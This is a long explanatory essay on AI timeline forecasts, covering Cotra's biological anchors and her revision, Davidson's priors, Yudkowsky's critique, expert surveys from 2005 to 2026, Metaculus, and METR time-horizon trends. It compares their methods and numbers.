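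Cotra was much less sure how long each example would last. A developer who adjusts a language model can tell from about a second's worth of text whether the change helped. If the model is learning to plan research projects, the developer might need months of its experience to tell. Cotra called this length of experience the effective horizon length. Her short horizon ran from one second to 17 minutes, her medium horizon from 17 minutes to 12 days, and her long horizon from 12 days to 32 years.

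The middle of the medium range, on a logarithmic scale, is about 30,000 seconds, or nearly nine hours. Cotra assumed the model would perform 10¹⁶ operations per second, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain. A rough calculation then gives 10¹⁶ × 30,000 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra worked with ranges instead of single values and adjusted them in light of existing AI, and her median was ten times higher.

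The genome anchor also uses the brain's speed, but the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, somewhat under a billion. Cotra assumed that each training example would last for years, because evolution provides only occasional feedback on how good a genome is.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³² | 15% |
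| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None: all of these are far too low | | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgments. She considered horizon length her largest source of uncertainty, and it alone moves the medians of the three neural network anchors by a factor of 100,000.

### When could anyone afford it?

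For the second question, Cotra forecast the effective compute that a developer could buy each year. Effective compute treats better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If a new method halves the operations a task requires, the same computer goes twice as far. She made three assumptions:

- Better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that differed between anchors.
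- The price of computing would halve every 2.5 years, until it had fallen a millionfold.
- Spending on the largest training run would climb quickly to about $1 billion in 2025. It would then double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest national economy, a limit she based on projects such as the Manhattan Project.

A simplified version of her model shows how these produce a date. It starts with the medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP and assumes that better algorithms also halve the requirement every 2.5 years.

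1. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. After two halvings of the price it buys 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10²⁶.
2. Algorithms also become four times as efficient by 2025, which raises effective compute to 1.6 × 10²⁷.
3. From then on, effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year (1.32 for prices × 1.32 for algorithms × 1.41 for spending). By 2041 it reaches 2.9 × 10³³. Spending is then $256 billion, close to 1 percent of the present American economy, and stops growing.
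4. Prices and algorithms alone now multiply effective compute by 1.74 a year. The last factor of ten takes about four years, so the crossing year is 2045.

If the requirement is ten times higher, the crossing moves to 2049. If it is ten times lower, it moves to 2041. While spending is still growing, a factor of ten makes even less difference, about two and a half years. The same calculation for every anchor gives these dates:

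| Anchor | Crossing year | Total weight by then |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2027 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 2037 | 20% |
| Genome | 2040 | 30% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2045 | 60% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2056 | 80% |
| Evolution | 2072 | 90% |

The total passes 50 percent in 2045 in this version because it counts each anchor's whole weight as soon as effective compute reaches the median. Cotra instead gave each anchor a wide probability distribution and, for each year, added up the chances that the requirement was no higher than what a developer could afford. Her full model gave an 8 percent chance before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100, with an even chance by 2052. She rounded the 2052 date to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

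The 2050 date is an estimate of when training transformative AI would become affordable, which may differ from when it arrives. Cotra thought her model probably overstated the chance of transformative AI in the near term, when regulation or a lack of suitable data might hold developers back, and understated it later in the century, when researchers might have found another way to build it. According to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, her median was 2090 under less favorable assumptions and 2040 under more favorable ones, so quoting only 2050 leaves out the wide range of estimates in her own report.

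### Cotra's revision to 2040

Two years later, Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median forward by ten years.

| | By 2036 | Median | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | About 15% | About 2050 | About 50% |
| 2022 | About 35% | About 2040 | About 60% |

Her main reason was that she had lowered the bar. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do most scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could quickly produce better ones. If the field needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI developers that sped up the work tenfold would reduce that to one year.

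This also made the short horizon more plausible. In 2020 she had thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills efficiently, and that training it to do so would require long examples. An AI that writes and tests code may not need that ability, because developers can train it on huge amounts of existing code and its tasks are much like those in its training. She therefore gave significant weight to the possibility that a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain would be enough.

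She had also underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. In the simplified example, correcting this error alone moves the crossing year from 2045 to 2041. She added that profitable AI products would probably attract more money for research than past trends implied, and that progress on several benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected.

Cotra also saw reasons for a later date. Language models had fewer commercial uses than she had expected, and researchers at DeepMind had found that the number of training examples should grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, faster than she had assumed. The second reason puzzled some readers, because the finding lets developers train better models with the same compute. Both views are reasonable given their assumptions. Cotra had fixed the model's size by comparison with the brain, so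 more examples meant more compute. Someone who instead fixes how good the model has to be would expect a more efficient training method to bring the date forward.

Readers also questioned the shape of her new forecast, which put 15 percentage points in the four years after 2036 but only 10 in all of the 2040s. Cotra answered that spending could not keep growing so fast forever, so the chance per year should fall once the boom ended. But one reader pointed out that this requires the boom to end around 2040.

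She acknowledged opposing pressures on her judgment. A large change to her forecast would make her earlier work look worse, which gave her a reason to revise too little. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and people constantly criticized her dates as too late and almost never as too early. In a written discussion in November 2023, she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for AI able to do 99 percent of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely.

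### Davidson's forecast without the biology

Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson approached the question in 2021 with almost no information about AI. He treated each year of research as another attempt at a goal of unknown difficulty and called the results semi-informative priors. Each year without success is a small piece of evidence that the goal is hard. If the chance of success in the first year was *f*, then after *n* failed years the chance in the next year is:

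1 / (1/*f* + *n*)

If *f* was 1 in 300 and the attempts began with the Dartmouth conference in 1956, then after 64 years without success, the chance for the year after 2020 was 1 in 364. Over the sixteen years to 2036, the yearly chances add up to about 4 percent. Davidson also counted attempts by research effort and computing power instead of by years. This raises the probability because both are growing, so the coming years contain more attempts than the same number of past years.

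Davidson's overall estimate was 8 percent by 2036 and 18 percent by 2100, compared with Cotra's 78 percent by 2100. The estimates differ so much because Cotra expected computing power to pass most plausible requirements within the century, while Davidson deliberately left out any estimate of what AI would require. His forecast would therefore have been much the same without GPT-3. It is a reasonable starting point, but by 2021 there was a good deal of evidence with which to adjust it.

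Open Philanthropy's methods therefore did not all point to 2050. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls that only Cotra's report had a median about thirty years away, while Davidson's priors gave much later dates and a subsequent report based on compute gave much earlier ones.

### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that Cotra's whole approach was unsound. He used imaginary conversations with earlier forecasters and with Open Philanthropy to argue that forecasters keep taking a quantity from biology, working out when computers will reach it and getting a meaningless date. He began with Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*, which put human-level AI at about 2010.

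His main argument was that machines need not use computation the way brains or evolution do. He said the amount an AI needs depends on how it works, which nobody will know until they are close to building it. He compared the method to predicting when AI will arrive from the brain's wattage. Nobody would do that, because brains and computers use such different amounts of power for such different reasons. He thought people made this mistake with computation because the difference was harder to see.

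Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's assumption about algorithms against history. If the compute required halves every 2.5 years, it falls by a factor of 16 in ten years. Researchers using 2006 methods could therefore have matched the 2016 Go program AlphaGo with 16 times its computing power. Yudkowsky found this absurd, because some new methods achieve things that older methods could not have achieved with any affordable amount of computing.

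He was also suspicious of the date itself. Cotra's 2020 report had a median of 2050, and according to a half-joking rule credited to the writer Charles Platt, forecasters always put AI thirty years away.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead Open Philanthropy, replied that Cotra's estimate was more useful as a rough upper limit than as a prediction. He argued that if a brute-force method becomes affordable by 2050, developers will by then either use it or have found something cheaper. Cotra had made the same argument in her report, so she had not overlooked new methods. Yudkowsky answered that the limit holds only if the brute-force method works. He suspected that larger versions of GPT-3, trained the same way, would stop improving not far beyond it.

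The evidence since 2021 favors Karnofsky on this point. Developers have scaled up the same general type of network far beyond GPT-3, although they have also added other kinds of training. But this does not show that the method can reach human level.

Karnofsky also doubted that past forecasts fit Platt's rule very well. He added that if transformative AI arrived between 2025 and 2040, Moravec's 1988 forecast of 2010 to 2020 would look impressive for its time. This is a fair defense, but it depends on an event that has not happened yet.

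Other critics accepted the idea of estimating training compute but disliked Cotra's method. David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020. His main criticism, recorded in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, was of its "ecumenical" approach, which gives some weight to each of several rival theories. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) develops a similar complaint. It argues that averaging helps when several sound methods each have random errors, but cannot rescue a method that is irrelevant to the answer, as the computations of nematodes seem to be. The essay gives the example of an economist whose forecast includes both the return of Christ and the arrival of helpful aliens. Nobody would trust the rest of that forecast, even if the two extremes cancelled out.

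Alexander argues in defense that the extreme anchors barely affect the result, because the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same date. The simplified calculation supports this, since its median and its medium-horizon date are both 2045. The extreme anchors therefore did little harm, but this also means that six anchors provide little more evidence than one.

David Schneider-Joseph found a more specific weakness, which Alexander passed on in *Open Thread 422* (2026). Cotra had estimated that machines were about 300 times less efficient than the brain, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given a similar answer twenty years earlier or later, so they are weak evidence about the algorithms of 2020. Yet Cotra counted algorithmic progress from that year. At her rate, twenty years of progress amounts to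 a factor of 256, so moving the starting year by twenty years would change the estimate almost as much as the 300-fold adjustment does.

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo kept the framework but replaced the anchors with his own estimate of the compute required, and got much earlier dates. His version avoids the complaint about nematodes but not Yudkowsky's deeper one, because Kokotajlo still had to guess a number that nobody had measured.

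### Cotra's growth rates against the measurements

In 2025 John Crox compared these models with Epoch's latest projections and its data on AI training since 2020. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) used Crox's figures to check Cotra's report.

| Growth per year | Cotra, after 2025 | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | 1.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
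| Effective compute | 2.5-fold | 10.7-fold |

Alexander gives Cotra's total as 3.6-fold, but her rates for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5-fold. The comparison in the first row is somewhat unfair to her, because Epoch's data come mostly from the years in which she expected spending to jump. Alexander judges that she was close on both spending and prices. She did not account for developers running their training for longer. In the simplified example, which uses her figures, a developer buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which xAI released that July, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

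Cotra's large error was in her estimate of how fast algorithms would improve. She had relied mostly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained image recognition networks from different years until each matched the Toronto network of 2012. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate because she thought researchers would improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on the broad abilities of a transformative model. She warned that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and that many readers would want to change her figure.

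The adjustment went in the wrong direction. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious gains, and matching a 2012 network had become an easy task. Even without the adjustment, the study's rate of about 1.7-fold a year is well below the threefold growth that Epoch reports.

With threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency from 2020 and Cotra's other assumptions unchanged, the medium-horizon crossing in the simplified example moves from 2045 to 2032. Crox put Epoch's figures into Davidson's 2023 model, which extends Cotra's to include AI speeding up AI research. Davidson's median had been 2043, and Crox got 2030.

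A critic who writes as Nostalgebraist had pointed out long before that Cotra's elaborate model depended on a few simple trends, and that she had based one of them, the algorithm forecast, on very little. Marius Hobbhahn, a researcher at Apollo Research, objected that she had used single values for the rates of such trends instead of ranges. Ranges would have given more probability to early dates. With single values, her model gave less than a 10 percent chance of AI arriving as early as many forecasters now expect.

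Yudkowsky had also said that Cotra's dates were too late, but it is less clear that he was right about the reason, which was that researchers would find new methods. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* credits him with foreseeing something like the models that appeared from 2024 onward, which improve their answers by doing more computation when they run. Alexander thinks this change was too small to count as a new paradigm and that most of the progress came from the trends Cotra was tracking. Both assessments judge her median by today's forecasts, since 2050 is still a long way off.

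Epoch's figures also have limits. Estimates of algorithmic progress vary about tenfold depending on the task, and tripling every year from 2025 to 2032 would require a further improvement of about 2,000-fold. The data don't show how much compute a transformative model needs, but they allow a rough test of the lowest anchor. Starting from GPT-3 and growing 10.7-fold a year, effective compute would have passed that anchor's median of 10²⁸ around the end of 2024, and AI had not transformed the economy by then. At the same growth rate, effective compute would pass the other five medians between 2028 and 2038, though sustaining that rate would eventually require impossible amounts of money.

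## Why have expert surveys so often given dates around 2050?

Pollsters have asked AI researchers about a dozen times since 2005 when they expect machines to reach human level, and most of the resulting dates fall between 2040 and 2061. The polls agree less than these dates suggest, because the respondents and the event they were forecasting changed from poll to poll.

### The polls from 2005 to 2024

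The earliest polls were very small. In 2005 the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge asked 26 contributors to conferences on emerging technologies when people would have the computing power and knowledge to build a machine that does everything a human brain does. The median answer was 2085. In 2006 Müller ran a poll in connection with the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth conference. Of the 123 people who answered, 41 percent thought machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 percent thought they never would.

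Polls at specialist meetings produced earlier dates. Baum and the Goertzels questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, and the median date given for a machine passing the Turing test was 2040. Sandberg and Bostrom polled 35 people at a 2011 conference on machine intelligence in Oxford, and the respondents gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2050. People who attend such meetings probably take the prospect more seriously than most of their colleagues do.

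Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, tried to reach a wider range of people. They asked four groups for the years by which HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing, using their lower standard for HLMI, the ability to do most human professions.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 |
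| Attendees of two AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 |

The median for all 170 respondents was 2040, the same as for the AGI group, which supplied 42 percent of the replies. If the Greek association had replied at the same rate as the AGI group, the overall median would probably have been later. The mean was 2081, because a few people gave very distant years. Müller and Bostrom sensibly summarized the result as "around 2040-2050".

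AI Impacts has since run four much larger surveys. It invites everyone who has recently published at certain leading conferences, whatever their views on human-level AI. It drew on two conferences in 2016 and six publication venues by 2023. The newest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, was published in September 2026 and reports answers from December 2024. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

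The table also includes three surveys by other teams. Toby Walsh ran the 2017 survey about technological unemployment. Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues questioned people at AI conferences in 2018, and Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed conference authors in 2019.

| Asked in | Respondents | Response rate | What machines can do | Year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 26 | | Everything a brain does | 2085 |
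| 2006 | 123 | | Simulate every aspect of intelligence | After 2056, or never |
| 2009 | 21 | | Pass the Turing test | 2040 |
| 2011 | 35 | | Human-level intelligence | 2050 |
| 2012–2013 | 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2017 | About 200 AI researchers | | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2061 |
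| 2018 | 165 | | 99% of human tasks | 2068 |
| 2019 | 296 | | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2042 |

Portfolio gives the 2022 survey's date as 2059, but Grace and colleagues say the date from their 2023 survey, 2047, is 13 years earlier than the 2022 one, which makes the 2022 date 2060.

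Doing every task better than people is much harder than doing most jobs as well as a typical person, yet respondents in 2023 and 2024 gave an earlier date for the harder goal than Walsh's respondents gave for the easier one. The year of the survey evidently affected the answers a great deal.

In the four AI Impacts surveys, the expected wait fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38, then 24, then 18. It shrank by 27 years over an eight-year period, so Platt's rule that AI is always thirty years away doesn't describe this series. The largest drop came in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

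### How three answers become a date

AI Impacts gets its dates by fitting a curve to each respondent's three answers and then averaging the curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that both steps require judgment calls.

Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, to each respondent's three answers. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot match all three. If someone gives a 10 percent chance within 10 years, 50 percent within 30 and 90 percent within 100, a gamma curve that matches the first two answers reaches 90 percent after just under 70 years. The fitted curve is therefore a compromise and may match none of the answers exactly.

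The choice of curve matters more when a respondent never mentions a 50 percent chance. Suppose a survey asks for probabilities by fixed years, and someone answers 10 percent within 20 years and 30 percent within 40. A gamma curve through those points reaches 50 percent after about 60 years, and a lognormal curve, another common choice, after about 65. The respondent gave neither date, so part of the forecast comes from the analyst's choice of curve.

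Combining the curves can then hide disagreement. Here are five invented respondents:

| Respondent | Chance by 2035 | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 95% | 99% |
| B | 70% | 90% | 99% |
| C | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| D | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| E | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| Average | 33% | 50% | 68% |

The combined median is 2050, the same as it would be if all five people agreed with C. But only C thinks 2050 is about right. A and B think human-level AI will very likely exist by then, while D and E doubt that it will arrive this century. This disagreement matters to anyone planning for 2035, because the group's average chance of human-level AI by that year is 33 percent, but would be 10 percent if all five agreed with C.

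If the analyst took the median answer for each year instead of the average, the group's forecast would be 10, 50 and 90 percent and would show none of the disagreement. Grace and colleagues average the curves, which at least keeps some probability on the early and late dates that a minority expects.

Real respondents disagree about as much as these invented ones. In the 2023 survey, when the answers about tasks and occupations are combined, the middle half of respondents' median dates runs from about 2045 to some time after 2120. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a report by the Forecasting Research Institute, attributes about half of the variation in its experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. Surveying more experts makes the combined date more stable from one sample to the next, but it doesn't reduce their disagreement.

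### How much the wording moves the date

In the AI Impacts surveys, experts gave dates near mid-century only for the question about tasks. They gave much later dates for when machines could do every occupation.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

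If AI Impacts had asked only about occupations, people would say that experts expect human-level AI around 2100 or later. Grace and colleagues publish both that date and the one around 2050, but news reports usually lead with the earlier one.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks what respondents can imagine happening between the two dates. If both 2023 forecasts were right, machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, including AI research, yet would be unable to take over some occupations for another two generations. He suspects that respondents assumed life would go on at roughly its normal pace. His criticism seems right about the combined forecasts, but no individual necessarily held both views, because AI Impacts put the two questions to different people, chosen at random. The groups should have had similar opinions on average, so the gap must come mostly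 from the questions and the order in which people saw them.

The dates also depend on the form of the answer. In 2023, people who gave probabilities for fixed years put HLMI 17 years later than people who named the years themselves, possibly because people adjust their answers to the numbers in the question. Someone asked when the chance will reach 50 percent has to name a year, whereas someone asked for the chance within 20 years can easily give a small probability.

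Much smaller differences in the standard can also matter. The people Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed in 2018 gave an even chance that machines could do 90 percent of human tasks within 25 years and 99 percent within 50, so raising the standard by nine percentage points doubled the wait. Most of the definitions in the main table fall in this range of difficulty, where a stricter or looser reading of "almost all" can shift the date by decades.

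The economist Robin Hanson got later dates still by asking about the past. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he describes asking AI researchers how far their own specialty had come toward human-level ability in the previous twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 percent, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, the rest would take roughly another two to four centuries. Hanson asked only about a dozen people, mostly before the success of large neural networks, and progress since then has clearly not been steady. But the researchers were describing progress they had seen for themselves, and their answers show that someone might honestly expect human-level AI in forty years while describing a rate of progress that implies three hundred.

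### The newer panels and Metaculus

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed the same people repeatedly, which lets it tell changes of mind from changes in the sample. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI industry professionals and policy researchers. It also has about 60 superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

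In April and May 2026 the institute asked experts and superforecasters about AGI, defined as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median arrival year of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Both medians are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100.

The experts' median probability for that condition was 80 percent, so a person who gave exactly those two answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 percent. That person's overall probability would reach 50 percent only when the conditional probability reached 62.5 percent (0.5 ÷ 0.8), some years after 2050. The LEAP date is therefore a little less optimistic than it seems, even before considering how demanding the definition is.

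The institute also had to decide who would judge whether AGI had arrived, so it asked respondents for the chance that most panelists would agree it existed. This gives the question a clear resolution, but respondents have to predict other people's opinions as well as the technology. Similar wording caused a mistake in an earlier LEAP report. The institute had asked what share of panelists would say in 2030 that the world resembled a scenario of "rapid" progress, and the average answer was 23 percent. The report presented this as the probability of the scenario, but someone could be certain that 23 percent of panelists would choose "rapid" and so be certain that most would not. The institute corrected the wording after a critic who writes as titotal objected, according to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*.

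Metaculus gives much earlier dates. Its question about the "first general AI system" requires a single system to pass four tests:

- a two-hour conversation test against expert judges
- a broad set of exam questions
- a set of programming problems
- assembling a model car from its instructions

In July 2026 the median forecast from about 1,900 forecasters was October 2032. The date for a "weakly general" system was August 2028. Such a system has to pass an easier conversation test, a reading comprehension test and a university entrance exam, and learn an old video game.

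The public Metaculus forecasts have not always moved earlier. In 2020 forecasters expected the first general system in about fifty years. By December 2024 they expected it in 2031, according to Benjamin Todd's *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025). During 2025 the median moved later, to about 2033, and then slightly earlier again. Changes of a year or two probably mean little, since forecasters join and leave. Metaculus also can't settle the question until somebody runs the tests, so a forecaster who thinks AI could pass them in 2029 but expects nobody to organize the model-car test until 2031 should answer 2031.

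People who run or study AI safety organizations also tend to give early dates. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leaders in AI safety and the study of threats to human survival gave a median of 2033 for an even chance of AGI. The median answer in the Cybernews poll that Playtech covers was earlier still, between 2029 and 2031. In that poll, 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent expected it in three to five. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is loose enough for some respondents to think that present systems meet it.

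| Group | When asked | Event | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Every task | 2042 |
| Published AI researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation | 2098 |
| People at the AI safety meeting | February 2026 | AGI | 2033 |
| LEAP experts | Spring 2026 | Better than top professionals at all non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| LEAP superforecasters | Spring 2026 | Better than top professionals at all non-physical work | 2047, if before 2100 |
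| Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | Four tests | October 2032 |
| Cybernews respondents | October 2026 | A wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029 to 2031 |

As of 2026, it is defensible to say that experts expect AGI around 2050 or in about five years, depending on the experts and the definition of AGI.

### What the dates are evidence of

People use expert surveys because AI researchers should know things that trend lines don't show, such as which problems are hard to solve with current methods and which results have been overstated. Sarma and colleagues list this direct knowledge of the field as the main strength of surveys. They also point out that the experts "necessarily lack track records on AGI prediction", which makes it hard to tell whether the knowledge helps. Weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day, but no AI researcher has had that kind of feedback on a date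 for HLMI. Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting.

Surveys disagree about whether experts expect slower progress in AI than other people do. In Walsh's survey, AI researchers were more cautious, giving a median of 2061, while readers of a news website who volunteered to take part gave 2039. In the LEAP results, however, Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of forecasts. The most likely reason for the difference is recruitment, since people who volunteer for a survey about AI and jobs are probably more interested in AI than the general public is. The comparison therefore depends more on how pollsters find non-experts than on what experts know.

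Forecasts of nearer events have so far not shown which experts to trust about distant ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares people who expected HLMI by 2030 with people who expected it later. Both groups predicted AI progress in 2025 about equally well. Those with later dates did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. People can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about HLMI, because they disagree about how much more progress is needed to get from high test scores to a machine that can do everything.

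The sudden change after 2022 also suggests that the dates do not reflect deep knowledge. In fourteen months, the forecast date for AI being able to do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date for every occupation moved 48 years earlier. ChatGPT surprised the public, but researchers had been able to study GPT-3 since 2020. If they had understood where that work was leading, a more polished version of it should not have moved their forecasts so far. The new models may have been informative enough to justify the change, but in that case the 2022 dates must have rested on a poor guess about the next year's progress.

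A common worry about surveys with response rates of 10 to 20 percent is that the people who reply differ from those who don't. If people who expected AI soon were much keener to reply, the survey would give too early a date. Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this in 2023 by paying respondents and revealing little about the questions in the invitation. They then compared the people who replied with those who did not, and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Katja Grace, who leads the project, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method, perhaps because an earlier write-up described it too briefly. These checks are reassuring about traits the team could look up, such as seniority and country, but they couldn't show what non-respondents thought about HLMI.

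According to Portfolio, the organizers of the 2024 survey think it probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues used to compile the invitation list. These people have seen models that others have not, but they also have money and reputations at stake in rapid progress, so including more of them would add both information and bias.

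Respondents' preference for round numbers probably explains some of the clustering around 2050. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that in 2016, respondents who named years for full automation of labor gave medians of 50 years for a 10 percent chance, 100 for a 50 percent chance and 200 for a 90 percent chance. They are unlikely to have calculated such round numbers. The published figure of 122 years, which comes from fitted curves and also includes people who gave probabilities, looks more exact than the answers behind it. Müller and Bostrom asked for calendar years, and two of their four groups had a median of exactly 2050. Someone who thinks "a few decades, maybe" still has to name a year, and 2050 is the obvious choice. Rounding makes the difference between 2047 and 2050 meaningless, but it doesn't explain why so few groups chose 2030 or 2100.

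The surveys are more reliable as a record of changing opinion. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) notes that its questions were nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022. If a question's wording pushes answers later by about the same amount each time, the differences between surveys are unaffected, even though every date is distorted. The dates have become earlier since 2022 for both tasks and occupations, so the change does not depend on which wording one prefers. Adding new conferences to the survey may explain a little of the change, but hardly all of it.

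The same record suggests that the older dates were too late by the respondents' own later standards. People who use their information well should be as likely to move a forecast later as earlier, because the forecast would already include any change they could foresee. The date for every task has moved earlier in all three repeats. That could be a run of surprises, and three revisions are too few to prove a pattern. Even so, it matters that the 2042 date comes from answers given in December 2024, before developers released any of the models of 2025 and 2026.

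## What do forecasts based on measured AI progress say?

Some of the current forecasts that put human-level AI soonest come from people who measure what AI systems can do, fit a trend to the measurements, and extend it to the level they equate with human-level work. Most of them use the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The AI Futures Project, the best-known group to use it, said in November 2026 that AI would probably be able to take over AI research in 2027.

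Like Moravec, these forecasters extend a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but they plot AI ability, while he plotted the computing power that might produce it. They still have to decide how far along the line human-level AI is.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's method:

1. Collect tasks that a computer can score automatically. The first version had 170, mostly in software, and the second has 228.
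2. Time people with relevant expertise on each task. The average time of those who succeed is the task's length. If nobody succeeds, METR estimates it.
3. Have an AI model attempt the tasks repeatedly.
4. Fit a curve to the model's success rate, which generally falls as tasks get longer.
5. Find the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. This is the model's time horizon.

The curve has the form:

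success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *b* is 1, the model completes 80 percent of tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20 percent of tasks four times as long.

The hours in the result are how long a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner. People often misread them as the time a model can work unattended, a mistake that *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) warns against.

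Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these horizons:

| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours, about as far as METR's tasks could then measure.

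Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) updated its tasks in January 2026 and estimated a doubling time of about 196 days for the whole series, but 89 days for models released since 2024. The horizon grows 3.6-fold a year at the first rate and 17-fold at the second. The old tasks had given 109 days for the period since 2024, so changing the tasks alone made the recent trend look faster. Later estimates of the doubling time are mostly near four months.

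The faster rate may not last. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January update, argues that it comes from a temporary boom in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power they spent on this, but they cannot do so for long. The essay predicts that a slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027.

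### From a horizon to a date

Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 12-hour horizon in early February 2026, is a convenient starting point. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000.

| Target | Doublings needed | Every 89 days | Every four months | Every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-month task | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| One-year task | 7.4 | November 2027 | July 2028 | January 2030 |

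The forecast date for AI to complete a year-long task moves by more than two years depending on whether the forecaster fits the trend line to data starting in 2019 or in 2024. Choosing a year-long task as the target instead of a month-long one makes the date ten months to two years later.

Neither target obviously amounts to human-level AI. Kwa and colleagues claimed only that AI would automate many tasks that take people a month within five years, if their results carried over to real software work. Most jobs consist of tasks shorter than a month, but they also require an employee to remember what happened last year and know whom to ask.

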